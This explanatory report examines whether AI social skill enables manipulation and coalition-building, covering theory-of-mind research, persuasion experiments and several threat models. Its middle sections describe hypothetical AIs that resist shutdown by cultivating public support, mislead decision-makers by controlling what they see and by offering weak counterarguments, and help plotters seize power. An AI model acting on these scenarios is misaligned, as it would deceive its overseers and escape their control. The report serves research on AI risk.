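# Interactive social skill in AI systems as a precursor to manipulation and coalition-building

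## What is interactive social competence, and how does it differ from manipulation?

Interactive social competence is the ability to reach a goal in live exchange by reading the other party, adapting to them and earning their trust over several turns. People use it to sell houses, calm patients and settle quarrels. AI safety researchers want to know whether language models have it too, because some of the disasters they worry about involve a model influencing people, such as by talking an employee into handing over access or gathering a group of allies. How much social skill a model would need for that is disputed.

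An invented case shows what the skill involves. An AI assistant at a shipping company needs write access to an old database so it can move customer records to a new system. Dana, who runs the database, has left the request pending for two days. The assistant has written four paragraphs on the merits of the new system, but before sending them it asks her what bothers her about the request. Dana replies that a contractor got the same access last year and kept it for months, and that she took the blame. The four paragraphs don't address this concern, so the assistant instead offers a one-day trial in which it can read the records but not change them, followed by write access that expires on Friday evening. Dana agrees to the trial. The next morning the assistant sends her the log, as promised, and points out that one of its searches slowed her server for a minute, which she had not noticed.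 By noon she is ready to approve write access, but then Omar from security joins the thread and asks who decided to let a machine write to the customer database.

By asking before arguing, the assistant learned what Dana knew and what she wanted. It adapted by dropping its prepared case, whereas many persuaders ask a question and then deliver the speech they had planned anyway. It earned trust with the log, and that sort of trust almost always takes several turns because a promise has to be made before it can be kept. When Omar arrives, the assistant also has to track what he and Dana believe about each other, as well as what each believes about the database. He has not heard about the expiry date, Dana would hate to look careless in front of him, and both of them will read whatever the assistant writes next. The number of opinions people can hold of each other grows quickly with the size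 of the group, from two between two people to ninety among ten. Anyone building a coalition, a group of people or AI agents who coordinate because each has a reason to join, faces this problem all the time.

### Fair and foul influence

The assistant persuaded Dana, because what it wrote changed her mind, but it may not have manipulated her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a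 false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which rearranges them, are separate categories.

The assistant could have gone wrong in each of these ways. It would have deceived Dana if it had told her that the window for the move closed that night when it really closed the next week. It would have manipulated her if it had reminded her every hour that her colleagues would lose their weekend because of her. Even if this were true, the assistant would have been relying on guilt where it should have given reasons. Locking her out of her own server until she approved would have been coercion, and giving her a form with "approve" already ticked would have been a nudge.

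Interactive social competence is a skill, while manipulation is defined by the means used to influence someone. Either can occur without the other. Someone who sends a mass email with a fake deadline manipulates the recipients without having to understand any of them individually, and a good mediator understands everyone in the room without tricking anyone. Safety researchers still worry about the skill because the same knowledge can be used for honest influence or for manipulation. Once the assistant knows about the contractor, it can offer an expiry date or hint that people might start talking about the contractor again.

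Some cases are hard to classify. If the assistant knows of a slower method that needs no write access and never mentions it, it has told Dana nothing false, but she has a wrong idea of her options. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is manipulation or ordinary advocacy. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply, because a transcript does not show what, if anything, a model intended. Akbulut and colleagues work around this by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages (appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and four others) and separately measuring whether people change their minds or act. They treat the attempt itself as a harm, which they call process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, where the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. They point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where these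 cause significant harm or are likely to. A fake deadline that Dana sees through would still be manipulation by the researchers' definition, but would probably fall outside the Act.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses different categories. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Notably, this definition adds feelings to actions and beliefs. Gausen splits influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, which is a model's capacity to produce messages that encourage people to treat it as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. Akbulut and colleagues instead treat deception as part of persuasion. The difference matters less than it seems, because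 Gausen adds that the three often work together. For example, a model may lie to win someone over, or use rapport to persuade. Separating them does show that trust has more than one source. Dana trusts the assistant because it kept its word, but she might have trusted it just as much if it had spent the week asking after her children, which would have been a much worse reason to trust it.

### Watching a mind and acting on one

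To work out why Dana was stalling, the assistant needed theory of mind, which is psychologists' term for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, wants and other mental states. In the classic test, a child is told a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two reasons not to infer much from a pass. First, a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally. Second, the test-taker only observes the story and cannot change how it ends.

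Moore and colleagues separate three kinds of theory of mind that a spectator test does not distinguish. Associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour, for example that people who stall often agree if someone reassures them. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as the causes of behaviour. In this view, Dana stalls because she believes the access will last longer than it is needed, so changing that belief should change her answer. Planning theory of mind uses such a causal model during an interaction to choose what to ask and say in order to change the other person's mind. Only planning theory of mind explains why the assistant asked its question before it had anything to reassure Dana about.

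Harder stories make a better test, but the model is still reading about other people rather than interacting with them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that criticism of the early benchmarks led to a second generation with stories guaranteed to be absent from the models' training data, and that GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on one of these, ExploreToM. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the skill such benchmarks test literal theory of mind. It contrasts this with functional theory of mind, which shows in how well a model acts with a partner. When models played simple games against very simple partners, either skill could be good while the other was poor. For example, a model could correctly say that its opponent always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors, yet keep playing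 scissors.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) put the model inside a scene like Sally's and had it create the false belief, by moving objects and by sending characters in and out of rooms so that they saw some events and missed others. Each item also had a question-and-answer version, which allows a direct comparison across 440 items that involved a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 370 of them as questions and only 148 as actions. GPT-5 passed 338 as questions and 350 as actions, and 74 of those 350 were items whose question version it had failed. For most of the models, a good score on the questions greatly overstated their ability to create false beliefs, and for the strongest model it was a poor guide to that ability. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The characters went wherever the model sent them, so the task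 included no conversation and no one like Omar.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, formally distinguish story tests of theory of mind from live interaction. In a story test, the model picks the most probable answer from a fixed list, and its score is the share it gets right. In live interaction, it has to infer the other person's state of mind from the dialogue so far, choose its next message accordingly, and repeat this after each reply; its score is a weighted sum over all the turns. The researchers took techniques that raise story-test scores and applied them to GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, both now old. No technique produced a statistically significant gain in maths, coding or editing tasks with a simulated user, but GPT-4o did improve in counselling conversations. The maths result is weak evidence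 about persuasion, since a tutor can often solve an equation without knowing what the pupil is thinking, but it shows that a higher benchmark score does not always carry over to live interaction.

Gausen argues that influence depends on who the target is, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place, so an automated test with simulated users can show that a model writes persuasive-looking arguments but not that they persuade anyone. The institute therefore prefers controlled trials with real people. But most of these trials pair one model with one person, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their own trials only partly address the manipulation of groups.

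### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An assistant that could have frightened Dana into approving but did not has a capability without the matching propensity. Capability is what a model can do at its best, and propensity, here, is how often it uses manipulative tactics under given conditions. Researchers add a third quantity, efficacy, which is how far an attempt changes the target's beliefs or actions. Capability is hard to observe directly, because a model may do poorly only because it lacks the right prompt or tools. Elicitation means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows the most it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* warns that without elicitation, policymakers risk underestimating what models can do.

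Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction mathematically. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of passing an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of passing. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, an assistant with too little persistence gives up after Dana's two days of silence, while one with too much pesters her until she blocks it.

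Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which they expect to be less persuasive for that reason. This assumes that manipulation works better than honest argument, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test manipulation either; their experiments covered colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Capability and propensity still need to be measured separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists psychological manipulation among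 the capabilities to assess, and treats the propensity to use a capability as a further question that affects how likely harm is.

### Three meanings of "precursor"

Calling social skill a precursor to manipulation or coalition-building can mean that neither is possible without it. Pistillo and Stix (2024) use the word this way in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They borrow from the analysis of nuclear plant accidents and define precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, simpler abilities without which a certain action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to pick locks, which requires a steady hand, which requires being able to hold a tool.

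The example also shows how easily the meaning of "precursor" can shift. Pistillo and Stix add that a thief who can pick locks is more effective than one who cannot. That is a weaker claim, because a thief who cannot pick locks might bribe the guard. A skill that raises the chance of success without being indispensable is a contributing cause. The link is weaker still if the skill just tends to appear at about the same time as the danger because both grow with general ability. The skill is then a correlated signal, which can help predict the danger without causing it, and a new training method could suddenly break the link. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether precursor capabilities will always precede and predict dangerous ones.

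How much a test result shows depends on which meaning of "precursor" is used. If reading people is a necessary condition, a model that fails every test of it cannot carry out the threat, and its developers need not worry. If reading people is only a contributing cause, the same failure just makes the threat less likely. Much writing on the subject leans towards necessity. The AI Security Institute runs a game in which a detective, human or AI, questions a player who may be lying. The Institute describes reading and manipulating human intentions as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The chain metaphor suggests necessity, because a chain fails if one link is missing. Slater and colleagues call planning for other people's beliefs "almost certainly necessary but not sufficient" for a model to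 reach a misaligned goal covertly.

Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt this. Moore and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, persuaded people even though it failed a task designed to require planning theory of mind, and they suggest that real-world persuasion may not need much of it. The AI Security Institute itself concluded in December 2025 that prompting and post-training (further training after a model's initial training) had the strongest effects on persuasion, ahead of model size and tailoring messages to the individual. If that holds for the dangerous cases, a model could manipulate large numbers of people without understanding what any of them thinks, and a test of social skill would miss the danger. But success at changing a stranger's opinion in one friendly chat may not predict success in those cases. Dana has a reason to refuse, she remembers what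 the assistant told her on Tuesday, and she can ask Omar. Moore and colleagues themselves expect that human persuaders may still do better than a model like o3 against people who think hard about what they hear. So the dispute is partly about models and partly about how many of the people a dangerous system would have to persuade are as guarded as Dana.

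## Which AI threat models depend on persuading or recruiting people?

The shipping company's assistant had to win over two people within a few days. Other threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how some harm could come about, may involve anything from one careless official to a quarter of a country, and require their cooperation for a single decision or for years. How much social skill this takes depends partly on the AI's alternatives. An AI with money can pay people, and one that can break into computers may not need their help.

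Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) is an early statement of the worry about AI persuasion. Much of their concern is about cost. A political campaign needs volunteers to talk to voters individually, but a companion chatbot that already talks to a voter every evening could ask her about the debate and work on her doubts about one candidate. They expected persuasive power to shift towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise. They were less sure that AI would persuade better than people do. A chatbot doesn't get tired and can draft many replies and send the best one, but it has no body language and can't recommend a restaurant from experience, and many people distrust machines.

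The loss of control they feared could happen without a plot. If most of a society's persuasive power comes from machines, people's beliefs may drift towards the views of the few who run the machines, or towards whatever makes people more profitable as customers. This drift is hard to check because no single step is decisive. Later threat models are more specific, so readers can ask at each step who has to agree, and to what.

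### Fraud and political campaigns

People already run romance-baiting scams on an industrial scale, so the steps are well known. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers, many of whom were trafficking victims. The scammers befriend or court someone by text message, then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The work has three stages. In the Hook, workers message strangers in bulk, find out who has money and who is lonely, and drop everyone else. In the Line, which lasts weeks or months, they send frequent personal messages to build trust. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

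The syndicates do not choose the Line's workers for their social skill, though the job seems to require a lot of it. They train newcomers quickly and give them scripts to copy and paste. Gressel and colleagues note that this makes the operation less reliant on individual social skill. The filtering in the Hook probably reduces that reliance at least as much. A scammer never has to win over someone as guarded as Dana, because he can text somebody else instead.

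A language model would therefore only need to match a coerced worker with a script, rather than outdo a gifted talker, and do so at lower cost. It may already do better than the worker. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text for a week with a language model and a human operator, believing both were human. Compliance with requests was 46% for the model and 18% for the operator. The trial was small, and it tested whether they could build trust, not whether they could take anyone's savings.

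Political influence requires persuading far more people, but each has to do less than, for example, send a stranger money. The number of voters a campaign must persuade depends on how close the contest is. Personal conversation is one way to persuade them, but Burtell and Woodside also describe a way that needs no conversation, in which floods of automated posts make an idea look more popular than it is, and people go along with what they think others believe. Here throughput, the amount of written content a persuader produces in a given time, can substitute for social skill, and so can an advertising budget. Whether any of these methods changes the results of real elections is a separate question.

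### Advising the people in charge

A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might benefit from certain decisions about itself, such as what it may access or how closely people watch it. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) analyse how such a system could mislead the people who make those decisions. They write risk as the product of how often such decisions come up, the probability that one goes wrong, and the damage if it does. That probability depends on whether the person discusses the decision with the system, whether the system tries to mislead them, whether the attempt works, and whether the decision takes effect.

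Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.009, or slightly less than one bad decision in a hundred. An organisation that makes a hundred such decisions a year would have about a 60% chance of at least one bad one, provided the decisions are independent. A system twice as persuasive would raise that to about 84%, as would the original system if it tried twice as often. Social skill is only one of the terms, so a mediocre persuader can be as dangerous as a good one if it has many more chances.

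The decisions are probably not independent, though. An overseer who catches one specious argument will look harder at the next, so a failed attempt can even lower the risk, as Levy and colleagues point out. They also expect it to take longer to change firmly held opinions, such as whether a whole field of research is promising.

Eight researchers who study loss of control or related subjects rated five scenarios of this kind. The median rating for four of the five was "realistic" or higher, but four of the five were also ranked worst by at least one researcher. Those who gave low estimates tended to think about obstacles, such as the difficulty of coordinating many copies of a system over a long time. Those who gave high estimates tended to assume that the system had overcome the obstacles, and asked how well persuasion would then work. Eight people are too few to settle how large the risk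 is, but their answers suggest that the disagreement is about how hard the surrounding steps are as well as how persuasive a model can be.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that an AI could also persuade people without an open sales pitch. It gives the example of a busy politician whose AI wants her to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI has been right many times before, including about a bill on which she overruled it and suffered the consequences. Over a month she reads a think-tank report, hears a remark from her chief of staff and gets a pile of letters from constituents. The AI has shaped all of these, and they all point the same way. When she asks for counterarguments, it gives her the weakest ones available, and she never notices that it is trying to persuade her.

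The AI in this story needs a record of good work and control over what the politician sees, but very little of the skill that the assistant used on Dana. Dana began to trust the assistant when it sent her the log, and a system that is good at its job will gain that kind of trust without trying. The danger here is arguably deference rather than persuasion.

The story rests on strong assumptions: AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, different systems collude, and there are no countermeasures. Politicians have long relied on technical advisers who know much more than they do, and democracy has survived. But it seems that no human adviser also summarised all of a politician's documents and advised most of her colleagues, so the risk depends a great deal on how much of an office's information passes through one system. A second system with different goals could expose the first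 if it could see the lie and the politician listened.

### Winning over the public first

An AI may need to win over more than a handful of well-placed people to take power. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another forum post, imagines an AI that understands history and psychology very well but cannot safely seize power by force, because people would notice and shut it down. If it won over a few of its caretakers, the company might split, unless it won over all the important ones at about the same time. Even then, a legislature, an angry public or a foreign government could step in. So the AI first tries to make shutting it down unpopular with as many people as possible. "Memetic" in the title refers to ideas that spread from person to person.

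The AI begins with the part of the public that takes up fanatical new beliefs most easily, which the post's author puts at perhaps 25 to 30%. In a country of 100 million people, that is at least 25 million supporters. Companies and political parties then find it useful to please these supporters, and richer and better-educated people follow because standards have shifted or they benefit from it. The same material has to appeal to each group differently. It offers believers something close to a religion, the middle class a promise of economic renewal, and the elite a hint that resistance is pointless and cooperation will be rewarded.

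This is by far the most demanding of the threat models. The assistant already had trouble when Dana and Omar read the same thread, and here millions of people with different reasons for joining have years to compare what they were told. The proposed answer is that anyone who grasps the more cynical message also has a reason to keep it from the others. That secrecy would be hard to maintain among so many people, any of whom could publish a screenshot. The 25 to 30% figure is also a guess based on history, not on a study.

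However, much of the work would not be live conversation. Followers recruit other followers, and a movement that benefits its members needs less charm. The author calls the idea very uncertain and concedes that it depends on AI staying at a middling level of ability for a long time, with only a few data centres able to run the best systems. The author also agrees with a commenter that a company could order its AI to do something like this, in which case the AI would not need its own goals.

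*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into the ones who make progress, or could win over the head of one AI company, whose products already reach a huge number of users. Either way, the AI would have to handle only a few people itself instead of millions, because its human proxies would do the rest of the recruiting. A charismatic proxy would also make up for whatever the AI lacks in presence.

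One objection to threat models that depend on persuasion is that people don't stay hacked the way software does. They notice odd events and push back. One reply is that political geniuses have taken over countries anyway. That shows it can happen, but most people who try it fail. Another reply is that an AI could back many candidates, but this assumes that nobody traces the failures back to it. A harder question is what the AI would do with power while it still needed people to run everything. One answer is that it would get them to build robots that could run things without them. If so, the AI would need human allies only until AI labour was good enough to replace them.

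### Seizing power with fewer allies

AI labour could also make a human leader less dependent on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems loyal only to the leader. By advanced AI, they mean systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A head of state might openly insist that military systems put the leader's orders first, or someone inside an AI project might secretly build in the loyalty. A few people might also have sole use of systems far stronger than anyone else's.

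This threat model requires less recruitment, but people still have to buy, test and deploy the systems, and many of them would object if they knew the purpose. The plotters have to mislead or overrule them, unless competition with other countries pushes everyone to move quickly. The plotters may also need many people not to intervene, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the other forces stayed out of it. The same researchers list persuasion among the capabilities that would help, alongside hacking and weapons design. AI labour probably matters most after the coup, when strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

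Side by side, the steps look like this. Most of the durations are rough, because the arguments behind them seldom give any.

| Threat model and step | Social skill it takes | People to win over, and for how long | What could replace the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: find victims | Little | Many strangers, a few messages each | Bulk messaging |
| Fraud: build trust | High with a wary victim, moderate with a lonely one | One victim per conversation, for weeks or months | Scripts, and dropping anyone difficult |
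| Fraud: take the money | Applying pressure | The same victim, until the money runs out | A fake investment site that shows early gains |
| Political influence: shift opinion | Low to moderate | Thousands to millions, until the vote | Throughput, advertising money |
| Misaligned adviser: become trusted | Low to moderate | One or a few decision-makers, for months | A record of good work |
| Misaligned adviser: mislead them | High if they are suspicious | The same people, for one decision or many | Control of the information they see |
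| Misaligned adviser: get the decision carried out | Tracking what several colleagues think of each other | Anyone who can object, for days or months | Hacking, if it makes the decision unnecessary |
| Public support: build a base | Understanding groups more than individuals | 25 to 30% of the public, for years | Followers who recruit others, material benefits |
| Public support: win institutions | Building a coalition | Leaders of companies, parties and agencies, for years | Shared profit |
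| Public support: keep them all | Holding a coalition together | Everyone above, for as long as the AI needs protection | Being too useful to switch off |
| Coup: control the strongest AI | Office politics | A few executives or officials, for months or years | Already being in charge |
| Coup: get loyal systems into service | Reassuring buyers and testers | Dozens or more, for months or years | Orders from above, secret loyalties |
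| Coup: seize power | Keeping other forces out of it | Commanders and their troops, for hours or days | Autonomous weapons, hacking |
| Coup: hold power | Little | The public, for years | AI workers, surveillance |

### How weak is the human link?

Gausen calls human influence "foundational to many other threat chains" in AI safety. She describes it as a weak link or critical juncture in risks such as loss of control and the exfiltration of a model's weights (copying out the numbers that make up a trained model). She is right that the link is common, since every threat model in the table involves people at some point, but that doesn't settle whether the link is weak.

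Levy and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where experts routinely call people the weakest link because their trust is so easy to exploit. That reputation comes from attacks by humans, who often found it easier to talk their way in than to break in. An AI system that was much better at programming than at conversation would find breaking in easier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats advances in deception or persuasion as one possible route to loss of control, and combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research as another. People also sometimes stop attacks, as in July 2026, when human vigilance kept an AI agent from getting malicious code into an open-source project.

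Gausen also defines influence broadly, to include effects on actions, beliefs and feelings. The politician who defers to her AI and the voter who sees a flood of fake posts both clearly count, but neither case requires the AI to read anyone closely or adapt over several turns. Human influence can therefore be common to many threats while interactive social competence is essential to only a few of their steps, mainly those where somebody is on guard or where several people must all keep cooperating.

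Blocking a step that the threat models share would still be a good defense, but no single measure works in every case. *Risks from AI persuasion*, also a forum post, suggests limiting the time people spend with AI and giving them ways to check that they are talking to a human. Such a check would seriously hinder a romance scammer, but it wouldn't protect the politician, who already knows that her adviser is an AI.

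An AI system could use money, hacking or AI labour as a substitute for social skill. Money gets people to do things without any rapport, but someone who works for pay can also reveal the plan or take a better offer. Hacking can remove the need for one person's permission, but it does not make anyone willing to defend the system afterwards. AI labour goes furthest because it removes the need for willing people, but it has to be good enough to run an army or an economy, and social skill matters most before then. If models become charming long before they can replace soldiers and engineers, recruiting people will for a time be the main way to get anything large done. If the two abilities arrive together, there may be hardly any such period.

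Some people who write about AI risk have decent reasons to think that hyper-persuasion, the power to talk almost any individual into almost anything, is unlikely to be a serious threat for now. Some skills have a low ceiling. For example, nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a careful child. Persuasion may have a higher ceiling than noughts and crosses but a lower one than chess. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has shaped people to persuade each other for a very long time but never shaped them to do mathematics, so AI may have a harder time surpassing people at persuasion than at mathematics. Cult leaders have also used drugs, isolation and group pressure, which are hard to apply through a chat window.

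In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the finding in the title, which counts against the idea that AI will be slow to match people at persuasion. The finding does not show that AI can talk anyone into anything, since the best human persuaders cannot do that either, but the threat models only require ordinary persuasion that works often enough on the people who matter. Doubts about hyper-persuasion do not rule that out. The scammer picks people who are easy to persuade, the politician only has to believe one more plausible claim from an AI that is usually right, and even the memetic cocoon begins with the most easily convinced quarter of the public.

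## How persuasive are current models in conversation, and why?

In text conversations between strangers, current models change more minds than debating champions or professional fundraisers do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the evidence suggests that models win because they have more to say, rather than because they understand people better than their human rivals do, at least in conversations of this kind.

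### Models against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, paid online participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text. Software matched each arriving participant with a human persuader, a model instructed to persuade, or, in the control group, a model that chatted about something neutral. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Before and after it, participants rated their agreement with three statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They report persuasion in percentage points (pp), which here means points on that scale. An effect of 10 pp means that agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the control group, after adjusting for each person's starting rating.

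The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people from the same online pool and 87 who had made it through a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had world championship experience. They chose their own topics, did research beforehand and held about five practice conversations each. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week early. The experts also competed for £1,000 cash bonuses.

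The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, moved opinion 8.2 pp more than the laypeople, 5.9 pp more than the canvassers and 4.6 pp more than the debaters. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 pp, so the models had almost twice their effect. No individual human persuader did better than the models.

Some of the debaters then came back for a second experiment with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Until then, nobody had told them how persuasive they were. In the first experiment alone, the debaters had trailed the models by 6.0 pp, somewhat more than in the overall comparison. After coaching they trailed by 4.1 pp, so coaching may have helped, but most of the gap remained.

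Changing a rating on a scale takes little commitment, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model increased them by 21.3 pence. The model persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

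That is a large difference, but it involved only a small sum of money. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that results for fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations, and guesses that AI persuasion in a broad sense, including relationship-building and mass persuasion, is still somewhere between the median person and the median professional. The experiment does show that the models' lead extended beyond questionnaire answers, though not that Claude could get anyone to sign up for a monthly payment.

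### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the second experiment Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed some of the models down. They made each reply wait about as long as a debater took to write one, and told the models to keep messages as short as a debater's. The models obeyed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day with the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where ℓ is the new limit, E is the length to match, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations. The limit for the other half is then (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words, which brings the final average to 51. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

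| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Persuasion compared with the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed models did about as well as the coached debaters, so the AI's lead seems to depend on its throughput. The researchers think throughput matters because it lets a persuader make more claims. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call claim density, and found about 37 for an unconstrained model and 12 for a slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference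 in persuasiveness between humans and AIs. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding alone would probably not work.

Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before, since the researchers fitted the relationship on a logarithmic scale. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 accounts for the whole loss of 4.2 percentage points, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points. By that estimate, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

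Whether the claims were true mattered less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims. Participants were also very bad at telling when their partner was making things up, as their sense that the partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell from their data why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. Many arguments together may also look like a strong case to someone who doesn't examine them. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person cares about, in which case a model could use volume instead of working out what matters to that person. The shipping company's assistant learned about the contractor by asking Dana what bothered her. Without asking, it could have sent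 her 37 assurances about logs, backups and deadlines, and one of them would probably have been an expiry date.

Tone was another possible explanation for the models' persuasiveness. An earlier experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), linked a model's advantage partly to maximisers, words such as "absolutely" that express full conviction. In the later contest, the models won even though they used fewer of these words than the humans did.

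### Do people argue less with a machine?

The models may also have had an advantage from being recognized as AI, regardless of what they wrote. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, had participants discuss questions of taste, such as the best time of day for a workout, with a language model instructed to argue against whatever view the participant held. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, with fewer "buts" and "howevers", and changed their minds more.

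Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no point in trying it on a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it cannot really hold an opinion or that somebody has programmed its position. Arguing makes people think of reasons for the view they already have, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade. Some tests supported this explanation. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had a goal of persuading their partner. The AI had no advantage when people received a message they couldn't answer.

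This offers a rival explanation for why the slowed models were less persuasive. Participants in the contest did not know whether they faced an AI, but a reply of nearly 300 words within a second strongly suggests one. Participants also rated the slowed models 7.5 points more human-like than the fast ones, so they may have been less persuaded partly because they took the slowed models for people and started arguing. Long, quick messages may also leave less opportunity to argue back, whoever writes them.

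Tomaino's effect can't be the full explanation, because the number of claims predicted persuasion just as well among the human persuaders, whom nobody had reason to treat as machines. However, there were only a few groups of human persuaders. A cleaner experiment would vary speed, length, number of claims and the label separately.

If Tomaino is right, adapting may also put a model at a disadvantage. The assistant asked Dana for her objection and then changed its request, which showed her that it could be persuaded, so she might reasonably conclude that it was worth arguing with.

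### From parity to a lead

As recently as 2025, the overall evidence showed that models and people were about equally persuasive on average. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two group averages by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. They found a g of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and even a g of 0.2 is usually considered small.

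The studies behind the average disagreed a lot, and the oldest used GPT-3. Since the search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models probably explain some of the change from parity to a lead over people in the following year, but the format changed too. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message, usually one of fewer than 200 words. Writing faster gives little advantage when each writer produces only one short message, so if the models' lead depends on throughput, we would expect such studies to find rough parity.

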